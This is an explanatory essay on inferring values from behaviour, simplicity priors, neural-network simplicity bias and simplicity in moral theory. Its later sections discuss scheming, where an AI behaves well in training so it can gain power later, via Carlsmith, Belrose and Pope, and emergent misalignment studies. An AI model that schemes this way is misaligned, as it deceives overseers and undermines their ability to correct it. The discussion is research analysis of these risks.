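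We could add particular biases to the model, but then we would have to measure them. Suppose Carla skips the gym. Going would take 6 units of effort today and bring some benefit tomorrow. If she weighs tomorrow as heavily as today and the benefit is 4, she is right to skip it. If she gives tomorrow half its proper weight and the benefit is 10, it feels like 5, so she still skips it, but by mistake. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves more generally that, for any degree of bias towards the present, there are utilities that fit the observed choices exactly. To measure the bias, economists have to assume something about the utilities, such as that they are the same in certain circumstances.

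### Watching people in different environments

Recent work shows fairly precisely how much of a person's reward function we can recover if we know how they plan.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the results from economics and machine learning. In a world with 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The person's behaviour gives us only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state must sum to 1. So even if we know exactly how actions lead to new states and how much the person discounts the future, we are 10 numbers short. Economists often supply them by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, such as doing nothing. If this assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly but may make wrong predictions about new policies. We can also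 fit noisily rational behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. This closely resembles the greedy account, since it rewards people for doing whatever they usually do.

The remaining ambiguity has a definite form. For any function h that gives a number to each state, we can replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

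where β is the discount factor, without changing the behaviour. For example, suppose we add 5 to a walker's reward for going in through a park's gate and subtract 5 for leaving the park. If there is no discounting and every walk ends outside the park, the two changes cancel, so the walker takes the same routes as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour in one environment can't narrow the reward down any further, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

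A new environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose builders reroute the path so that the gate leads straight back to the street. With the altered reward, the walker would now gain 5 on each trip through the gate and never lose it, so they would keep walking through it. If they don't, we can reject the altered reward. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect what they should do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment may not be enough even with unlimited feedback, and confirms this on 200 randomly generated layouts.

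*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to choose the environments. The method first tries each available environment, then collects demonstrations wherever they are expected to reveal the most about the reward. After n rounds, the upper limit on the loss from acting on the inferred reward is roughly proportional to 1/n in every available environment. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. In other environments, some error may remain however many rounds are run.

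These guarantees assume a noisily rational expert whose η we already know, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If we assume the wrong η, this adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour we assumed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes the requirement of near-optimal behaviour and proves that, under certain conditions, a finite number of imperfect demonstrators is enough. But we have to know roughly how far each of them falls short, which in Ben's case is part of what we were trying to find out.

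The new results therefore remove only the ambiguity that remains after we have fixed the planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the planner is also unknown, so we can change it along with the reward function in every environment at once.

### Learning from people whose goals we know

If we know what somebody is trying to do, we can observe how they go wrong. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about their serves. The researchers could do this because they reasonably assumed that the players wanted to win the game, and made some assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs.

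In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues used the same idea to learn biases. As Schwarzer and colleagues describe it, one of their algorithms trained a neural network to act as a planner, using pairs of known rewards and the policies that simulated agents followed. Given a new agent's policy, the algorithm then searched for the reward that would make the network produce that policy. The method uses observations of the planner acting on many different reward functions, which Ben's case lacks.

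Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the earlier team's benchmark, it came close to the best possible score for every kind of biased agent. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with known rewards. In one experiment, the arm only gestured towards where an object should go, without picking it up. A second arm trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, where 1 means it reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. With the true rewards it scored 0.903, and the methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. In an easier task, the network coped well even with demonstrators that reached for the wrong place, as long as their errors were consistent.

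This is strong evidence that systematic mistakes are no obstacle once we have examples with known goals. But the method needs new behaviour to come from the same source as the training examples. Researchers can ensure this and set the goals themselves when they simulate agents, but they have to assume both when they study people. For example, we could pay Ben to choose salad in a laboratory and record how often he fails. To apply the results to his lunches, we would have to assume that he wanted the money and that he makes the same mistakes when pursuing his own goals.

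Beliefs also make preferences harder to infer. If Dan never takes the ferry to work, he may dislike boats or may not know that the ferry runs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that leaving such factors out of a model can lead researchers to mistake beliefs and constraints for part of the reward. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) covers people who weigh the cost of information when deciding how much to gather. In the simplest version of the model, researchers can still recover some of these people's utilities without knowing their beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Recovering the rest is much harder without that knowledge. These results assume that people gather information rationally.

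### What people say about their mistakes

People often tell us which of their choices are mistakes. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that remarks such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now" should rule out the degenerate accounts. Armstrong replied that a remark is another piece of behaviour, and that we need some assumption to tell whether it is true. On the greedy account, for example, Ben says he regrets the cake because he wants to say so.

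One natural normative assumption is that we can trust what people say about themselves. This would rule out the greedy account, but we would also have to believe Anna every time she promises to visit, even when she is insincere. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are unaware of some of their own biases, so even honest reports leave out many mistakes.

A few reliable reports could still let us infer many other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help. We can infer, without ever seeing her at a clinic, that she values being vaccinated. This relies on the normative assumption that people value the means to their ends. That is much weaker than assuming that they always act on those values, so it allows for the possibility that Miriam wants the vaccine but keeps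 putting it off.

### Looking inside the head

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and the difference may be visible in their brains. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins.

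Alice may want the money and have concluded from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet in this hand both lead her to call. If we could read the algorithm in Alice's head, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

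The impossibility result leaves out this kind of evidence, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only what people do. The evidence can also be used alongside simplicity to choose between accounts of Alice. Two accounts may agree about her behaviour but disagree about her brain, and a scan could then count against the one with the shorter program.

We would still have to interpret what we found. The algorithms in the example have named variables, such as one for Alice's cards and one for her chance of winning, but neurons have no labels, so we would have to work out what their activity represents. Suppose we found one process in Ben's brain that drives him towards cake and another that makes him regret eating it. We would know much more about why he eats as he does, but we would still have to decide which process a helper should follow.

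## What the origin of values says about their simplicity

We can't work out what Ben wants from his behaviour and a preference for short programs alone, but we also know something about where his wishes came from. If we knew how often a process produces each reward function, those frequencies would be a sensible prior, just as the frequency of a disease is for a patient. In the last section, a helper had reason to take away Ben's cake if the tempted account had a probability above 1/3. If the process that produced people like Ben leaves 80% of them tempted, the helper should take the cake away, whichever account has the shorter program.

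The origin of values would justify a simplicity prior over them if the process that produced them yields simple values more often than complex ones. This is an empirical claim, and it may be true of only some processes. We can't test it just by counting how often past cases had simple values, because we would have to infer those values from behaviour too, so we also need evidence about how the process works.

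### One criterion, many desires

Natural selection has a simple criterion. Genes spread if the animals carrying them leave more copies of those genes, through their own offspring or through relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. People evolved under this criterion, but they enjoy many different things, including sweets, music and sex with birth control, instead of having one equally simple desire. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*.

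An animal could in principle care only about its genetic fitness, and eat because it had worked out that food leads to offspring. It would have to understand that eating sugar in autumn builds up fat, which gets it through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have offspring in summer. Early brains couldn't work this out, but they could learn which foods tasted good, so natural selection favoured brains that found sugar rewarding. Rewards for building nests, scaring off competitors and helping siblings evolved in the same way.

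Much later, some of our ancestors became able to plan. Evolution can't redesign a whole brain at once, and a much smaller change was enough for them to start planning how to get the things they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky describes the result as "a thousand shards of desire".

The complexity-of-value thesis, as described in LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short program or formula captures them. Yudkowsky also holds that value is fragile, meaning that a future with everything we value except one important thing could be dull or empty. That is a separate claim, because someone with a long list of desires might not much mind losing one.

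The evolutionary history is good evidence that people have many separate desires, but weaker evidence about how long a description of those desires would be. A thousand desires at 100 bits each would take 100,000 bits, which is only about 2,000 words of plain text. But a word like "friendship" is a short description only for readers who already understand it, and a program that had to define it from scratch might be very long. The history is also evidence about the desires people start with, and someone who thinks carefully about theirs might end up endorsing only a few.

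Our evolutionary history suggests that Ben likes sugar whether or not it is good for him. This makes the tempted account more credible because of a fact about our species, not because the account is simple. Selection for fitness can't by itself rule out the account with both signs reversed, because an animal that wanted to starve, and planned to avoid getting what it wanted, would eat the same food and leave the same number of offspring as a normal one.

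### What we learn from knowing that values are complex

People sometimes reject an account of human values because it is too simple. Yudkowsky warned that calling something complex doesn't narrow the possibilities much, since complex things have little in common. In the comments on *Rationality Reading Group*, an online discussion of his work, one reader recommends aiming for simplicity and justifying any added complexity.

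Huemer's numerousness argument implies that a particular simple account of human values can still be more probable than a particular complex one. If we are 99% sure that human values are complex, but there are a million complex accounts and only ten simple ones, then a simple account is on average about 1,000 times as probable as a complex one. Any particular account of either kind is still almost certainly false.

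A more detailed account can also be wrong in more places. If each detail has an independent 90% chance of being right, an account with five details has a 59% chance of being entirely right, and one with twenty has a 12% chance.

However, this argument supports leaving details out (Sober's "razor of silence") but not denying them (his "razor of denial"). "Ben likes sugar" is safer than "Ben likes sugar, music and long walks", but evolution makes "Ben likes only sugar" very improbable. Someone who acts on a short list of Ben's desires is usually relying on the razor of denial, because they give no weight to anything missing from the list.

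Another commenter replies that knowing that values are complex can still help someone tempted by a theory too simple to be true. This seems right, because it gives us reason to distrust the ten simple accounts as complete descriptions, though it doesn't show which of the million others to believe.

### Networks that favour simple functions

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can repeat the process that produces them. A network calculates its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes to reduce errors. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured which functions a network tends to compute before any training.

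Each function in their main experiment takes seven bits and returns one, so it is a table of 2⁷ = 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting tables. They estimated each table's prior probability as the proportion of samples that produced it. To estimate a table's complexity, they wrote its answers as a 128-bit string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns.

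They found that simple tables were far more probable than complex ones. For a table f with estimated complexity K(f), the probability followed a limit of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants. In the network with the strongest bias, probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of tables with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel and each level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Huemer's numerousness argument had to assume that the levels were equally likely, whereas here it is approximately what the researchers measured.

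Earlier studies had found a similar bias but couldn't change it much, so they couldn't rule out that some other feature of networks explained why they learn well. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution. With the widest one, they estimate that the simplest tables were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average table, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex tables. Even a small change in the bias matters. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2⁻ᴷ, the total for each level would grow as 2^(0.1K), so level 120 would get about 1,000 times as much as level 20.

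They next trained networks on 64 of the 128 answers until the networks made no mistakes on them, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ tables fit the training answers, and a table chosen at random from these does no better than guessing on the other 64. When the correct table was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. The difference shrank for more complex tables, and both networks did badly on the most complex, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. Networks trained on two standard image collections also did worse when the researchers weakened the bias, though these networks were too large for the full calculation.

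This is strong evidence for a simplicity prior over the functions that such networks compute. The prior describes the network, not the world, so we don't have to assume that the correct answers are simple. It is less clear how far the result extends to the largest models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in these models probably comes from other biases, which training introduces.

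### Simple outputs that rarely occur

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory can help explain it. Since any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, the experiment established only a match with one popular kind of compression. Sterkenburg considers this just a starting point, and we still need to find out which data suit the bias.

Mingard and colleagues report that other measures of complexity give similar results, which partly answers this. The match was also not inevitable, since the networks could have favoured tables that ordinary compression can't shorten. But Sterkenburg's caution matters for conclusions about values, because a bias towards strings with repeated patterns is not obviously a bias towards having few basic desires.

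Simple outputs can be rare even by a single measure of simplicity. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, studied four systems: a basic model of computation, economic time series, the shapes of RNA molecules and random polynomial curves. In each, complex outputs were always improbable, but many simple outputs were improbable too.

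Each value in the economic data became a 1 if it was above its series' average and a 0 if it was below. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s is simple and common, because any steadily growing series produces it. A run of 1s with a single 0 in the middle is equally simple by the measure used, but about 1,000 times rarer, because it requires one very low value among many high ones.

They also tested how often the simpler of two outputs is the more probable one. This was true 78% to 82% of the time when they drew outputs in proportion to how often the system produced them, and 63% to 80% of the time when they drew evenly from the list of different outputs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Simplicity is therefore useful evidence about what a process will produce if we know nothing else, but knowledge of the particular process can easily outweigh it. They note that neural networks also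 have simple functions that rarely occur.

### From functions to goals

In these experiments, simplicity is a property of a function, meaning the network's output for every possible input. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a policy. A goal is part of an explanation of a policy, and either can be simple when the other is complex. A table of the best move in every chess position would have extremely high Lempel–Ziv complexity, although the goal of checkmate is short to state. Conversely, a diner with elaborate tastes who always orders the dish of the day has a very simple policy.

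A prior over functions therefore doesn't give us a prior over goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even if we knew exactly which function a network computes, every reward function would be compatible with it. To infer the network's goals, if it has any, we would also need to assume something about how they produce its outputs.

Human evolution doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have used it as an analogy to argue that AI systems trained by current methods would have preferences very different from ours. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their arguments aren't based on evidence. Human evolution shows that a simple criterion can produce many desires. But natural selection acted on genes that build brains, whereas training adjusts a network's parameters directly, so we can't assume the results will be alike.

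### Whether training favours goals that lead to scheming

Some AI safety researchers worry about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines an argument that simplicity makes this more likely. Almost any long-term goal could give a capable system a reason to behave well in training, because this would help it survive to pursue the goal. A system that isn't scheming needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions honestly. Since many more goals lead to scheming, the simplest of them may be simpler than any goal that produces good behaviour without scheming, and training that favours simple goals may therefore favour scheming.

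Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". A goal can be simple because it takes few lines of code to write down, or because the network needs few parameters to store it. Some people also call a hypothesis simple just because it is probable, which makes simple hypotheses more probable by definition. He finds the case for measuring simplicity by parameters most convincing, because a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others.

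He then estimates how much a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That leaves at most about a million parameters per concept, or a millionth of the total. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it. Once the network has the concept, the goal only has to point to it, and 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. At one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion.

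Whether this is negligible depends on how training favors simplicity. Fifty parameters are a tiny share of the network's capacity. But under a prior that halves a goal's probability with each extra bit, a goal 50 bits shorter is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as probable. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, and Mingard and colleagues found such a prior only for whole functions. Without evidence about how training treats pointers to goals, we can't tell which calculation to use.

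Taken literally, the argument also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training would tend to produce systems with that goal, even if every training task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. He adds that scheming may itself need extra parameters, since the system has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other systems, but the difference may be very small.

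He also identifies a gap in the argument that a bias towards simple functions extends to goals. Training might favour simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a system that models them benefits from a bias towards simplicity. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no true goals for it to model.

### Counting functions and counting goals

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack the related argument that training will probably produce a schemer because more goals lead to scheming than don't. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems in adding two four-digit numbers. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions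 give wrong answers on other problems, but the network still learned to add.

This objection is decisive against giving every function equal credence, but less effective against giving simple functions more weight. Belrose and Pope parody that second argument too. They describe a network that fits the training examples and gives the same answer to everything else, and they say this should count as simpler than learning to add. But such a network would have to record which 992 problems it had seen, which takes thousands of bits, whereas a rule for addition is short.

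Commenters on their essay add that a simple function leaves more of a network's parameters free to vary, so more settings of the parameters produce it. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise. Some of them think that, even with this weighting, most of the probability goes to goals we wouldn't want. One argues that training can't distinguish between goals in a sufficiently capable system, because good behaviour in training would serve all of them.

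Another commenter replies by citing a video-game experiment. An agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin in just a few per cent of training levels, the agent learned to collect it, even though infinitely many stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. This is good evidence that training can correct a simple mistaken rule, but the agent was much too limited to scheme, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about capable systems.

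Belrose and Pope also deny that a system has a goal separate from its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Natural selection couldn't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since both catch the same food. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope conclude that there is no precise goal, and that we should ask only how the frog or the network will behave. On this view, training can't favour simple goals, because goals are only our summaries of behaviour.

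This avoids the problem of choosing between accounts that agree about all behaviour. It leaves open how a system will behave in situations unlike its training, as Belrose and Pope acknowledge. But they offer a reason to expect it not to scheme. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, and a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices subtle signs that it can get away with scheming. So a preference for simple functions might count against scheming even if a preference for simple goals would favour it.

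*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, restates the argument that goals compatible with our survival are a tiny part of the vast space of possible goals. According to the post, such an argument applies only if we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, so we still need to know what training favours.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Recent experiments give some evidence about whether training favors simple values. Training a language model further on a narrow task can make it behave badly on many unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. A possible explanation is that the model learns "give bad answers" because it is a simpler rule than "give bad answers only on this subject".

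Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, which fits the explanation from simplicity. But they also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Earlier training therefore seems to affect how the model behaves, and a measure of simplicity that ignores what a model has already learned would miss this.

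The effect may also depend on accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers removed these differences, they could make the models misaligned and then realign them repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but says that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

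These studies measure how models answer questions, so they bear more directly on the simplicity of functions than of goals. A model might answer badly on many subjects because it acquired a single bad goal, or because training changed a habit that affects many of its answers. We might hope to see the difference inside the model, but *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence that the misalignment has a stable signature there.

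## Simple moral theories if there are moral facts

If moral realism in Zhao's broad sense is right, a moral theory's simplicity might be evidence that it is true. Many moral philosophers seem to assume this, since they prefer theories with one basic principle even when these conflict with common moral judgments. But most arguments for simplicity come from science, and moral theories don't predict the results of experiments.

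### Occam's razor in philosophy

Huemer thought that his four accounts of why simplicity matters in science do not carry over to two philosophical disputes. One is between physicalists and dualists about the mind. The other is between nominalists, who think there are red things but no such thing as redness, and realists about properties. Physicalism and nominalism posit fewer kinds of things than their rivals, and their defenders often treat this as evidence for them.

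The track record of science doesn't help justify a preference for simple philosophical theories, because philosophers have no similar record. They haven't agreed on large bodies of theory, and their theories haven't produced impressive technology or successful predictions. Even if simplicity is a sign of truth in science, it may not be one in philosophy, because philosophers rely more on intuitions and thought experiments and usually claim that their theories couldn't have been false. To judge whether these differences matter, we would need to know why simplicity works in science, which the track record doesn't explain.

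The normalisation argument requires an infinite series of theories, each positing more things of the same kind than the last. When Leverrier posited one new planet, he could have posited two, three or any other number. Physicalists and dualists both accept that there are thoughts and brains, and they disagree about how the two are related rather than about how many of something there are.

The numerousness argument might even favour dualism. At least three theories posit one basic kind of state, which could be physical, mental or something neutral that underlies both. Only one of the usual theories posits two kinds. If we divide our credence equally between the two groups, and then equally among the theories in each, physicalism gets 1/6 and dualism gets 1/2. Huemer thinks this way of grouping the theories is too arbitrary to support any conclusion, including that dualism is more probable.

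The remaining reason, the Occam factor, doesn't favour physicalism, since physicalists and dualists can both fit whatever correlations scientists find. If nominalists can explain why some things are red, they could presumably have explained any other property equally well, so their theory gains no support from fitting this one. If they can't explain it, the evidence refutes their theory. Huemer allows that simplicity might be evidence in other philosophical disputes, or for some fifth reason, but he thinks anyone who appeals to it should explain why it is evidence.

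### Two replies to Huemer

Some philosophers reply that the arguments do apply. For example, physicalism implies that every physical effect has a physical cause, while dualism allows that minds move bodies in ways physics can't explain. If half the probability of dualism goes to versions where this happens, learning that every physical effect has a physical cause would favour physicalism by two to one. Huemer objects that scientists haven't yet explained everything in the brain physically. But incomplete evidence can also favour physicalism, so this part of the reply seems right. It doesn't help against dualists who already accept that all physical effects have physical causes.

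The same philosophers argue that Huemer counted too few theories. If there are four possible kinds of substance, there are four theories with one kind and six with two. If we split our credence equally between these two groups, each one-kind theory gets 1/8 and each two-kind theory gets 1/12. With ten possible kinds, each one-kind theory gets 5% and each two-kind theory about 1.1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument relies on counting substances, such as angels, that neither physicalists nor dualists believe in. If we ask only how minds are related to brains, as Huemer does, we have no reason to count the extra theories.

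Brenner gives a different reply in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*. He argues that it is "objectionably arbitrary" to treat simplicity as evidence in science but not in metaphysics without identifying a relevant difference. One proposed difference is that experiments can test scientific theories. Brenner answers that infinitely many scientific theories fit any finite set of data, so scientists must still choose between theories that have passed the same tests. He also thinks there are no good general arguments for simplicity even in science. If so, Huemer's failure to extend such arguments to philosophy doesn't show that philosophy differs from science in this respect.

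Brenner has a good case against people who, like Swinburne, treat simplicity as a basic sign of truth. They need a reason to trust it in science but not elsewhere. But while he discusses several other arguments in detail, he doesn't do the same for the Occam factor, which follows from Bayes' rule once we have chosen our models and priors. Someone who trusts simplicity because of the Occam factor can, without being arbitrary, ignore it in disputes where both theories fit any possible evidence.

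Some of these arguments apply better to moral theories than to physicalism. A moral theory can have any number of basic principles, so the normalisation argument applies. But it constrains only the tail of the series, so it gives us no reason to prefer one principle to seven. The numerousness argument also applies. If 20 features could make an act wrong, there are 20 theories with one such feature and 190 with two, just as the detective had 20 single suspects and 190 pairs. A particular one-feature theory can therefore be more probable than a particular two-feature theory, but this is no evidence that only one feature matters.

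### Using the razor against moral facts

Occam's razor may also threaten moral realism. In 1977, the philosopher Gilbert Harman denied that there are objective moral facts, arguing that we don't need them to explain our moral judgments. We can explain why Anna's neighbours think she does wrong by describing their upbringing and feelings, whether or not she does wrong. It is much harder to explain why astronomers see Neptune without supposing that it exists. If we don't need moral facts to explain our judgments, that is a reason not to assert that they exist, but Harman needs a further reason to deny that they do. The Occam factor provides one only if some possible judgments would have counted against his view. If upbringing and feelings could have explained any judgments, his view gains no support from fitting the ones we actually make. Realists can also reply that moral facts make acts right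 or wrong, and that we shouldn't expect them to explain our beliefs as well.

### Ten duties or one principle

Moral *pluralists* think there are several basic obligations. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015) gives the Ten Commandments as an example, and contrasts pluralism with the views of John Stuart Mill and Immanuel Kant, who each had a single basic principle. Zhao argues that the reasoning behind the Occam factor gives moral realists a reason to favour a single principle.

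Suppose ten kinds of act are all wrong, including injuring someone, breaking a promise and failing to return a kindness. A pluralist can explain this with ten separate duties. If each duty might or might not have existed, independently of the others, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong, and only one matches the facts.

Someone with a single principle might say that all these acts are wrong because they cause suffering. If causing suffering always makes an act wrong, and nothing else does, then the pattern is fixed. Other theories of this type pick out a different feature, such as being unfair. With m possible features, there are at most m patterns. If we spread each view's probability evenly over its patterns, and one of the features fits, then for n kinds of act

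P(facts | many duties) = 1/2ⁿ

P(facts | one principle) = 1/m

With ten kinds of act and 20 possible features, the two probabilities are 1/1,024 and 1/20. If we start with equal credence in the two views, we end up favouring a single principle by about 51 to 1.

### When moral judgments are mistaken

We have to work out the moral facts from our judgments alone, and some of those judgments may be wrong. For example, if causing suffering is the only thing that makes acts wrong, it may be fine to break a promise to someone who has died. Most people would disagree, so a defender of the principle has to say that they are mistaken.

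Suppose that each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being mistaken. If the best of the 20 features conflicts with k of our ten judgments, then the probability of those judgments on the single-principle view is

(1/20) × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ × 0.1ᵏ

This slightly understates the probability, because it leaves out the 19 features that fit less well. On the pluralist view, the probability is still 1/1,024, because each act was equally likely to be wrong or permissible, so we were equally likely to judge it either way.

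| Conflicts | Probability with one principle | Probability with many duties | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0174 | 0.00098 | 18 to 1 for one principle |
| 1 | 0.0019 | 0.00098 | 2 to 1 for one principle |
| 2 | 0.00022 | 0.00098 | 4.5 to 1 for many duties |
| 3 | 0.000024 | 0.00098 | 41 to 1 for many duties |

Each conflict divides the odds for a single principle by nine, because a judgment is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. Zhao is therefore correct that a realist can sometimes reject a common moral judgment because it conflicts with a simpler theory. But in this example, two such conflicts would outweigh the theory's simplicity.

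### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculation treats injuring people as no more likely, in advance, to be wrong than permissible. Few pluralists would accept this. Suppose a pluralist thought each of the ten acts had a 90% chance of being wrong. The probability that all ten are wrong would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 5% for the single principle. If no judgments are mistaken, this favours pluralism by seven to one. Neither view is favoured if the pluralist gives each act about a 74% chance of being wrong.

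This reply is fair only if the pluralist has grounds for the 90% besides the judgments we are using as evidence. Otherwise the pluralist's view resembles the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts the data perfectly because someone designed it after seeing them. If some duties are plausible in advance, some features are too. If we give causing suffering half the credence of the single-principle view, instead of 1/20, the odds again favour a single principle, by about 1.4 to 1.

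The single principle's advantage also depends on how many features we allow. For any pattern of right and wrong, we can define a feature that fits it, such as "being either an injury or a broken promise". If we allow all these features, there are as many of them as there are patterns, and the single principle loses its advantage. Excluding such artificial features seems reasonable, but it already relies on a preference for simple or natural ones. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" created the same problem for Solomonoff induction. Ordinary features also come in several versions. A utilitarian has to decide whether to count total or average well-being, and whether well-being consists of pleasure or of satisfied desires. With four versions of each of the 20 features, the advantage for a perfect fit drops from 51:1 to about 13:1.

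Comparing one principle with ten unrelated duties also leaves out the theories in between. Suppose an act is wrong if it has either of two features. With 190 possible pairs of features and a 10% error rate, a two-feature theory that fits all ten judgments has a probability of about 0.0018. A single principle that conflicts with one judgment has almost the same probability, but if it conflicts with two, the two-feature theory is about 8.5 times as probable. Evidence against unrelated duties may therefore support a short list of principles instead of utilitarianism.

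Finally, the two views may not deserve equal credence initially. Zhao suggests that this explains a division among realists. Moral naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations because they think nature has them. Non-naturalists think morality is a separate domain, so they see no reason to expect it to be simple. If a non-naturalist begins with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of many duties, even a perfect fit leaves those odds at about 2 to 1.

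Most realists think that the basic moral principles couldn't have been false, but we can still assign them probabilities, because we can be uncertain about necessary truths. Brenner points out that he doesn't know the billionth digit of pi, but is more confident that it is even than that it is 3. The probabilities in Zhao's argument likewise measure how confident we should be.

### Ross's confidence and Huemer's doubts

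W. D. Ross thought that we have several *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. For example, if Anna promised to visit her father, she has a duty to go, but she should stay home if her child is seriously ill. In a passage that Zhao quotes, Ross wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". He believed that a mature person who thinks carefully about these duties can see that they are self-evident, like the axioms of mathematics.

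Huemer also relies on moral intuitions, but he thinks many of them are false. They may come from the prejudices of a particular society, or depend on how someone describes a choice, so he is willing to accept theories that conflict with a lot of what people believe. This doesn't contradict his view that simplicity is no evidence for physicalism, because an intuition may be unreliable whether or not the theory that conflicts with it is simple.

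The result of Zhao's argument can reverse depending on how much error we expect in our moral judgments. Suppose we have judgments about 30 kinds of act, and the best of 20 possible principles conflicts with six of them. If we expect a 1% error rate, which is close to Ross's view, the judgments favour many separate duties over the single principle by about 24,000 to 1. If we expect a 20% error rate, they favour the single principle by about 16 to 1.

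Zhao concludes that a realist should favour revisionary theories if they either expect morality to be simple or lack confidence in ordinary moral judgments. The second condition isn't always enough. With ten judgments and two conflicts, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% only reduces the odds for many duties from 4.5:1 to about 2.9:1. If our judgments were no better than coin flips, they would support neither view, and we would have to rely entirely on our priors. A pluralist's priors might not favour a simple theory.

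### Fitting a theory to moral intuitions

Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) makes this point about moral philosophy in general. He compares moral theories to curves and moral intuitions to noisy measurements. A scientist who expects more measurement error should rely more on priors and less on fitting every point, and Beckstead thinks a moral philosopher should do the same. He says this isn't just an analogy, because intuitions are data and Bayes' rule applies to them.

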